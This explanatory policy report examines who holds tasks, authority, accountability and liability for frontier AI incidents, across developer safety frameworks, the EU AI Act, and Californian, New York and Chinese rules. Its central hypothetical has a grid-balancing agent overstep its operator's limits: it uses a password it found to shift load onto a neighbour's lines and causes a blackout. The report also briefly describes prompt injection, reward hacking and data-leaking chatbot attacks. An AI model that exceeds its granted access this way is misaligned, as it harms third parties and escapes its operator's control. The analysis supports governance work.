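# Government and Industry Roles in Frontier AI Safety and Responsibility for AI Incidents

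## What does it mean to assign roles for frontier AI risk?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that people build on them. An agent is a model with access to software tools that can carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending commands to other machines, without a person approving each step. Usually no single organisation controls all of such a system. One company trains the model, another rents out the computers it runs on, and a third deploys it. People harmed by a failure may have dealt with none of these companies. Assigning roles means deciding in advance which of these parties must test the system, which may stop it, which must explain a failure and which must pay for it.

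Roles for managing frontier AI risk are still largely unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk-management standards address narrow systems, and that emerging frontier safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management or may even undermine it. For the problems it identifies, the paper names the actors best placed to work on them: developers, deployers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and outside evaluators. The number of actors involved is a large part of what makes assigning roles difficult.

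### The parties

A developer trains a frontier model and decides on its release. A cloud provider rents out the computers on which the model runs. An evaluator, which may be a private firm or a government body, tests the model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The two government evaluators that matter most here are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, which changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI in 2026. The extra S stands for "super", because an executive order now has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

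A deployer uses a model built by someone else in its own work or products. The operator is whoever is running a given agent at the time. This is often the deployer, but a developer testing its own agent before release is also an operator, as is a government evaluator during a test. Some deployers run critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, finance, health and other services whose failure would endanger the public. Regulators write and enforce binding rules for these companies. Security agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), circulate warnings and help victims, mostly through advice. When NIST, the US standards agency, took comments on agent security, commenters proposed a similarly supportive role for government, in which it would offer guidance on implementation, help with information sharing, and promote standards.

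Last come the people harmed, who appear on few organisation charts.

A hypothetical case shows how these parties are connected. A power company uses an agent to balance the load on its network at night. The company's engineers built the agent on a developer's model, which they access through a third party's cloud. Their written instructions limit the agent to the company's own network. While trying to clear an overload, the agent finds a password for a control gateway that the company shares with a neighbouring utility. It uses the password to shift the overload onto the neighbour's lines. Protective equipment there trips, and 30,000 of the neighbour's customers lose power. Agents typically involve this kind of mix of systems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* summarises an industry coalition's observation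 that agents work across both office computing and the technology that runs physical equipment, and connect tools and data from many vendors.

### Four things that "responsibility" can mean

The question of who was responsible for the blackout can have four different answers, because responsibility can mean four things. It can mean a task that someone has to perform, or the authority to decide, for example to switch the agent off. It can also mean accountability, the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, or liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty.

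Managers have long distinguished responsibility from accountability. In a common type of planning chart, the "responsible" party does the work and the "accountable" party answers for it. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), applies this distinction to AI and often assigns the two roles to different organisations. For example, the model's supplier is accountable for filtering harmful content, while the organisation using the model is responsible for it. For controlling who may log in, the cloud provider is responsible and the organisation using the system is accountable.

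Liability can be assigned separately from both. *Overview of Security Processes* (2016), a whitepaper from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), sets out the company's division of security tasks. It opens with a notice that AWS's liabilities to customers depend on its agreements with them, and that the whitepaper is not part of those agreements. A customer could learn from it who patches which software, but not who is liable for the losses if a patch comes too late.

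The power-company case divides as follows.

| Kind of responsibility | Who holds it | Where nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The developer tests the model and documents its weaknesses; the cloud provider keeps its customers' systems apart; the power company sets the agent's permissions and watches it; the neighbour guards its own equipment | Watching the shared gateway for commands from an agent |
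| Authority to decide | The power company can stop its agent; the cloud provider can suspend the account; the developer can withdraw the model | Stopping the agent on the neighbour's behalf |
| Accountability | The power company answers to its own regulator and customers; the developer answers to the power company, as far as their contract goes | Explaining the agent's conduct to the neighbour's customers |
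| Liability | The power company in the first place, and others if a contract or a court brings them in | Losses that no contract covers and no court can trace to a fault |

The gap in authority is easy to overlook because three parties have an off switch. The power company can stop only its own agent, and other utilities may be running agents on the same model. Only the developer can halt them all, and it doesn't know about the blackout until somebody tells it. Halting them all also may not be a good idea if some of the utilities' networks have come to depend on their agents.

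One small precedent supports making the deployer pay. CoSAI describes an airline whose chatbot promised a customer a bereavement fare that the airline's policy did not allow. The airline refused to honour the promise, the customer sued, and the airline had to pay $812.02 under a Canadian ruling. That customer had dealt with the airline directly, and the error was obvious. The neighbour's customers, by contrast, have no contract with the power company, let alone with the developer, and would first have to find out what the agent did.

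### The model from cloud computing, and why agents strain it

The usual template for dividing such duties is the shared responsibility model from cloud computing, which lists the security tasks of a provider and those of its customer. AWS was an early user of the idea. Its undated blog post *Updated: AWS Security Whitepaper* announces a fourth edition of the whitepaper that discusses "shared responsibility principles".

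The reasoning behind assigning roles appears in an official text of September 2011, *NIST Cloud Computing Reference Architecture* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2011). It explains that a company that owned its own machines controlled everything from the hardware to the application. In the cloud, the provider and the customer each control a part of the system, so they share the duty to protect it. The paper proposes assigning each safeguard to the party in the better position to put it in place. For instance, a provider that rents out bare computing capacity typically manages the first administrator accounts, while the customer typically manages the accounts of people who use its application. The paper also includes a role for an auditor, a party independent enough to check whether the safeguards work.

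AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the provider responsible for security "of" the cloud (buildings, hardware, and the software that divides one machine among many customers) and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. The boundary depends on the product. A customer who rents a virtual machine must patch its operating system, while one who rents managed storage leaves the operating system to AWS but still classifies the data and sets the permissions. Every product has a boundary, though, and after a breach an investigator can usually tell which side of it the fault was on, because a rented server doesn't act on its own but runs the software its customer installs.

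An agent does have conduct, and that conduct depends on both the developer and the operator. The agent's behaviour comes largely from the developer, who trained the model, and its permissions come from the operator. The blackout would not have happened if the model had reliably kept to its written limits and left the password alone, or if the operator had stored its passwords properly so that the agent could not find them. The test that Liu and colleagues proposed still works for each safeguard individually, since the power company is better placed to lock up passwords and the developer to train a model that respects instructions. It gives no clear answer for the combination, because the developer never sees the power company's network and the power company cannot inspect the training.

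The first of two opposing remedies is to rely more on permissions. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and research groups told NIST about agents. The consultancy BCG argued that security now depends on what a system is permitted to execute, where it used to depend on what a model can generate. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, all wanted at least one layer of enforcement that sits outside the model and follows fixed rules. Two policy groups, FAI and CSET, cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time, which makes a model's own refusal a poor safeguard. Relying on permissions is convenient for developers because it leaves much of the work to their customers, but given the attacks' success rate, it is probably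 also right.

The other remedy shifts accountability from users to builders and suppliers as agents become more independent. CoSAI grades autonomy from level 0, where the software only gives information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At the bottom of the scale, the user is accountable for everything. In the middle, whoever built the application is accountable for the agent's behaviour. At the top two levels, the builder shares that accountability with the supplier of the underlying agent software. The power company's agent, which works alone at night while staff deal with exceptions, would be at level 4.

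This is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's first principle, that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. The principle works well for components but badly for an agent's behaviour as a whole, where accountability is again shared. CoSAI's worked example, in which an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into leaking personal data, has a related difficulty. CoSAI finds four accountable parties: the model's supplier for its susceptibility to the trick, the cloud provider for isolation, the application's builder for the missing guardrails, and the deploying organisation for its rules on what data the chatbot could reach. CoSAI wants to replace the usual blame-shifting between vendors with an inquiry into which layer failed and who must repair it. That is an improvement for the engineers, but it leaves the person whose data leaked with four parties to pursue.

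The evidence is also spread across several companies. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop noted that model suppliers, resellers, cloud providers and others may hold the technical records and the means of repair. They called for contracts that provide for notification, audit rights and evidence. Without such terms, the power company might be unable to explain what caused the blackout.

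### Four ways to the same blackout

Who should act, and who should be held responsible, also depends on the kind of incident. The original case is a control incident, because an agent, without instruction, took significant action that broke the limits its operator had set. If an employee with a grudge had ordered the agent to overload the neighbour's lines, that would have been misuse by a person. If a criminal had hidden instructions in a maintenance bulletin, and the agent had read and obeyed them, that would have been an attack on the AI system, known as prompt injection. If the agent had stayed within its limits but misread a demand forecast, that would have been a malfunction.

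Officials have drawn these boundaries in more than one place. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) proposed two categories: attacks, in which AI is the target, and misuse and malfunction, in which AI causes the harm. It counted "reward hacking", in which a model games its measure of success, as a malfunction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans guidance along the same divide, with one part on attacks and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction, because a perfectly secure system can still do damage. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies defined control incidents separately when they published ten practices for organisations that train and test agents.

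The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this definition excludes whatever an agent does under prompt injection, because the agent is then following somebody's instructions. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security firm calls this a blind spot. He has services to sell, but he has a point from the neighbour's side of the gateway, where the lights are out whether or not the agent was following instructions. The neighbour's engineers would see a stranger using a valid password and would reasonably report a break-in rather than a control incident, while the power company was still looking for a software fault.

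### Voluntary commitments and binding rules

Whether anyone has to perform a role depends on its source. A developer's safety framework is a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to tests, safeguards and decisions. By itself, it is a promise that the developer can rewrite. A contract binds only the companies that signed it. A law binds everyone it covers, and an authority can usually impose penalties for breaking it.

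The ten October practices are voluntary, but ignoring them may not stay harmless. A legal analysis in the National Law Review predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI with reasonable care, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. The forecast is plausible because a company that skipped a well-known precaution would have to explain why, even if the law didn't require it.

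The practices offer less to the neighbouring utility. TechRadar's contributor complains that they address the organisations that train or test agents, and perhaps those that deploy them, but not the outsiders whom an agent harms. The practices are indeed not addressed to those outsiders, but they do advise operators to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems were used only to reach another target. The operator might therefore notify the utility, but it is not obliged to.

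The first question is who has assigned which tasks to whom in developers' policies, laws, voluntary accords, and the security plans that governments and companies write together for sectors such as electricity. The second is what those sector plans have achieved. The third is whether clear roles are enough, or whether every task could be assigned and the neighbour's 30,000 customers still have nobody who is accountable to them.

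## What do developers' own safety frameworks leave to governments?

A developer's safety framework assigns tasks only within the company that wrote it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three deal with catastrophic or severe harm. A night without power for the neighbouring utility's 30,000 customers would almost certainly not be severe enough to qualify, so the frameworks would do little for those customers even if every company kept its commitments.

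### From threshold to publication

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. A third concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could sabotage important work. The fourth, automated research, is the most instructive because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met that threshold.

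Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Progress has doubled when one year brings the gains that previously took two. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubled progress would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

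OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

The next step is evaluation, which now depends less on test scores and more on argument. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its case on misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) as eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is a useful check on the reasoning but hardly an independent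 opinion.

When a model crosses a threshold, safeguards are called for. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security controls against theft of the model. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development work in the company and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both staff and models.

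Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

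At other companies, it is harder to tell who makes the decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has independent experts grade AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. The graders could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. At xAI, Elon Musk's company, they found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds have little practical effect.

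Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discloses that it has made redactions, and shows the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. It must bring in an outside reviewer if a model in the report has crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions are so heavy that an outsider could not judge the conclusions. Company officials or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy, and the trust can also ask for a review at any time. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's equivalent as two reports with each launch, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work.

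Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about the company's direction. But the requirement to bring in an outside reviewer applies to a model that has met the threshold, so a company can announce that it has reached its most serious threshold without necessarily triggering the review.

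The announcement also appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The regulator that received it polices what companies tell investors but has no authority to decide whether the research is safe.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise was simpler. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this meant Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

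Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with two lists. Four later revisions mostly changed thresholds and review procedures, and both lists remain in version 3.4.

The first list covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. It will keep up its weapons safeguards, publish Risk Reports and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. It will also keep an anonymous channel for staff who suspect a breach of the policy, and pay an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic sets the Roadmap goals, which are "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them. At least one goal involved real work with a measurable target, which was to find ways past Anthropic's own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its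 reward programme together. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports completing this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early.

The second list holds recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under these recommendations, a developer at the research threshold should be able to show that even a state-backed team could not steal its model and cause a catastrophe with it, and that insiders, including the chief executive, could not misuse it. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their safety and whether each case is good enough. If governments do this through national regulation, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards.

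Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every frontier developer, so if one careful company stopped while careless ones continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Some commitments to delay remain, all conditional on competitors:

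- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will try to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

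The list leaves out the most awkward case, in which several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, though it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

Critics object that this is a different kind of promise. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the earlier text was plainly unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said its pledge depended on others if it had always meant that. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complain of shifting standards and want the pledge restored. The institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without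 comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not rise. An online review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the structure of that version more sensible than the old one, but objected that it sets no level of assurance its safeguards must reach and so "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic's argument about incentives is good, since a unilateral pause might well hand the lead to someone worse. But outsiders could check the old pledge more easily, because they only needed to know the state of Anthropic's safeguards. To check the new commitments, they would also need to know how close every competitor is and how well each protects its models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information itself.

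### What developers promise to tell governments

The pledge to stop had also been part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Each company also agreed to assign roles and responsibilities internally, and to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, including its home government, "as appropriate".

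Those two words left each company to decide what to tell its government. The table shows what three of them decided. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, as the Future of Life Institute quoted it in late 2025.

| Company | When it informs a government | Whom it names | Verb | What it wants governments to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | No clause on notifying a government about a model; it shares policy recommendations on the most worrying routes to new chemical and biological weapons | "policymakers" | "will" | Have third parties judge every frontier developer's case for safety, under harmonised rules |
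| OpenAI | No commitment that graders could find in late 2025 | Nobody | None | Outside its framework, it has called for global institutions that can slow development when needed |
| Google DeepMind | When a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | "appropriate government authorities" | "aim to" | Outside its framework, its chief executive has said he would support a pause |

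Anthropic used to have the firmest clause on notifying government. In late 2025 the institute quoted Anthropic's promise that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the second of its safety levels, a clear trigger that applied before anything had gone wrong. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no equivalent. Anthropic deals with legal duties in separate documents, so a statute may still require it to make such reports.

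Google DeepMind's clause applies later and leaves more to the company's discretion. The company must first judge that the model has reached the level, that the risk is unmitigated and material, and that telling the authorities would make frontier AI safer. Even then, it only aims to share "relevant information". By then, a government would learn that safeguards were missing or had not worked.

The institute's graders found no commitment by OpenAI, Meta or xAI to notify a government when a model crosses a danger threshold. They did find that OpenAI and Meta had agreed with Anthropic and Google, through the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though it is unclear how the companies use the agreement.

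Z.ai, a Chinese developer without a published framework, described the most specific arrangement with a government. It told the institute in a survey that it had named contacts at government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for reaching them. This is the company's own account, and Chinese rules already require developers to report unlawful content and misuse to the authorities.

The 2026 edition of the index, published in July, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts graded the evidence up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their marks. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. On information sharing, the domain that includes notifying governments, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. These grades are a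 poor guide to notification alone, because incident reporting and government notification together make up one of the domain's ten indicators. Anthropic received its B+ under a policy that no longer contained the notification clause. The written recommendations are a better guide, and in them the panel still wanted OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

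Companies have kept the Seoul commitments unevenly. Most of the large American signatories published frameworks and named internal roles, but Mistral and Z.ai, which also signed, still had no full framework in July 2026. The promise not to build what a company cannot make safe has been replaced by conditions about competitors. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now cover some of the other commitments, and according to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for those laws. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but it still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework. In September, several developers signed the voluntary White House Accord.

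### The tasks that nobody holds

The largest task these frameworks leave to governments is deciding whether a risk is acceptable to the people who bear it. Anthropic's executives must explain whether they think a model's benefits justify its risks, which most companies don't commit to doing. But they decide on behalf of a company that gains from the release, and the public has no vote, representative or right of appeal. An outside reviewer can publish disagreement but cannot stop the release. When the US government wanted a model withdrawn in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 under export-control powers, which are unrelated to the company's thresholds.

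Nobody adds up the risk from all developers. Each company assesses its own models, and may argue that they add little to the danger others have already created. Five companies could all make that argument in good faith while the total risk kept rising. Anthropic's policy depends on knowing its competitors' safeguards, but no framework assigns anyone to collect that information. A government could collect it and assess the combined risk, since it can demand confidential information from every developer and doesn't sell models itself.

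Companies also choose which harms their frameworks cover. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. Its earlier framework had included a threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that much of the problem may need a response from society, but that this does not excuse the developer. OpenAI could drop the category without any regulator agreeing to take it on.

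Anthropic has asked governments to fill several of these gaps. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that measures such as transparency laws were not enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. By November he had gone further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

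There is a tension when a company asks the state to limit work that the company is racing to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus as meaning that the company will host evaluators but will not slow down alone, and that using AI to build better AI is the core of its business plan. This position is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning about collective action, since no company would fall behind its competitors under a speed limit that binds them all. But until a legislature passes one, each company decides how fast to go, and at Anthropic the chief executive and one officer make that decision.

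## What does the law require of developers and of public authorities?

The main frontier AI laws require developers to assess the risks of their models, write down how they will manage those risks, publish part of what they have written, and report serious incidents. They do not set the speed limits that Amodei proposes. The laws mostly give regulators powers they can choose whether to use, such as demanding documents or imposing fines. They require regulators to act much less often, so a regulator could often ignore an alarming report without breaking the law.

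### The European Union's rules for models

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is what a developer trains, and a system is a product that contains one, such as the power company's load-balancing agent. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops either one and brings it to market or into use under its own name.

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those at the frontier. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's summary, explains that regulators classify models partly by the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) used to train them. Above 10²³ operations, the European Commission's AI Office considers a model general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model's capabilities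 match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the wording that has applied since July 2026, sets out four basic duties for providers of general-purpose models. Each provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that want to build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The AI Office and national authorities receive the technical documentation only if they ask for it.

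The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting incidents. These providers must also protect their models against theft and attack.

These duties are broad, so independent experts spelled them out in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

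METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates what the Code means in practice with a sample policy for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The policy draws mainly on the Code and partly on Californian law. Under it, the developer always analyses four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI dropped a category similar to the last of these from its own framework in 2025. The developer runs a full assessment before release, and then at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the six-monthly assessment if nothing relevant about the model has changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed.

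The developer then compares the results with its own risk tiers and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. METR notes that the Code lets developers choose tiers other than those in METR's example. It also warns that it does not think its example reduces risks to acceptable levels. Under European law, a regulator can therefore require a company to have thresholds, but the company still proposes what they are.

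The Commission can challenge what the company proposes by demanding information, evaluating the model itself, and requesting measures that include restricting or withdrawing it. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company, and it must take into account what the company promised under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

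The Act does not require the Commission to use these powers. The Commission does not have to approve a frontier model before release, and the Act sets no deadline for responding to a developer's risk assessment. A developer that has submitted everything on time can therefore release the model without having received a response.

### Roles inside the company

The Code also regulates who inside the developer is responsible for systemic risk, a matter most laws leave to companies. It distinguishes four functions, which appear in METR's example as oversight, ownership, support and assurance.

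Oversight means supervising how the company manages risk, which a risk committee of the board might do. Ownership means managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents. It would typically fall to executives who run the activity that creates the risk, such as the head of research. Support and monitoring could go to a chief risk officer, who should not also be in charge of the core business. Assurance means checking on the board's behalf whether the whole process is adequate, which is a job for internal auditors or an outside firm. Companies can adapt this arrangement to their size and structure, but they must give the people responsible enough staff, money and access to information.

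This is a clear improvement on a framework that doesn't make clear who can halt a release, which is what the Future of Life Institute's graders found at Google DeepMind. It separates the people who want to launch a model from those who check it, but it doesn't settle who prevails if the head of research considers a risk acceptable and the risk officer disagrees. All four functions may also sit within the developer, in which case they ultimately answer to its own directors and shareholders.

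### Those who make a model and those who build on it

Most companies that build on a frontier model do not take over its maker's duties. The European Commission says that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. Its guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and ordinary adaptation uses far less. The maker still has its duties if it keeps the model inside its own products, or uses it only for internal processes that are essential to a service it offers to others.

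The maker must give builders enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties, though it may still protect its trade secrets. No equivalent rule entitles the maker to see the builder's network, which it would need to do to foresee how the model might behave there.

If the blackout happened in the EU, the power company would be both a deployer, because it uses the agent, and the provider of the system, because its engineers built the agent. The developer would still be the provider of the model. The Act counts AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, and an agent that prevents overloads may well qualify. In that case, the power company would have to assess the system's risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and report serious incidents.

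The power company that connected the agent to its network does not yet have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply and to 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported. For now, the law places stricter duties on the developer than on the power company. The neighbour's customers will be able to complain to a national authority that somebody has broken the Act, but the Act gives them no say in what the authority does next.

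### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comparable federal statute, so the binding rules come from individual states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", in effect a safety framework like those Anthropic and OpenAI already had. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries cover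 work that outsiders would otherwise rarely hear about, such as using unreleased models to automate research.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that replaced a firm pledge with a conditional one, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would have to explain the change but would not need permission. The penalty is also small for a company with billions in revenue, so the law probably has more effect through publicity and the risk of a public lawsuit than through the penalty itself.

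California's SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers and the public can report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. From 2027, it must produce an anonymised summary every year. The law does not require the office to investigate incidents, warn the people affected or order a developer to stop.

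SB 53 does not require an outside audit either. Two California laws from 2026 began as proposals for outside checks. As first proposed, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that obtained a certificate would have had some protection in court. AB 1405 was first proposed as a state register of AI auditors. A register could help the public judge whether an auditor is competent and independent, but it would not by itself require anyone to hire one.

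New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor then negotiated a version much closer to California's law, which relies on disclosure. When her office announced the agreement in December 2025, it put the maximum fines at $1 million and $3 million. But New York also added an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them every year. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience examining companies than an emergency agency.

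Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. A developer that operates nationally must therefore follow several states' rules, although a single published framework can probably satisfy many of the requirements they share.

### China and South Korea

China gives the state a larger role before release. Companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator can use these filings to raise objections before the public has used a product, which neither the Commission nor California's emergency office is required to do.

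China's 2023 measures, by contrast, require a provider that finds unlawful AI-generated content to remove it, adjust the model where necessary and report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that this reporting system is not directly tied to catastrophic events. It also describes separate rules on synthetic media that require "timely" reports but do not specify a number of days. Providers that break the 2023 measures face warnings, orders to correct the fault, suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data.

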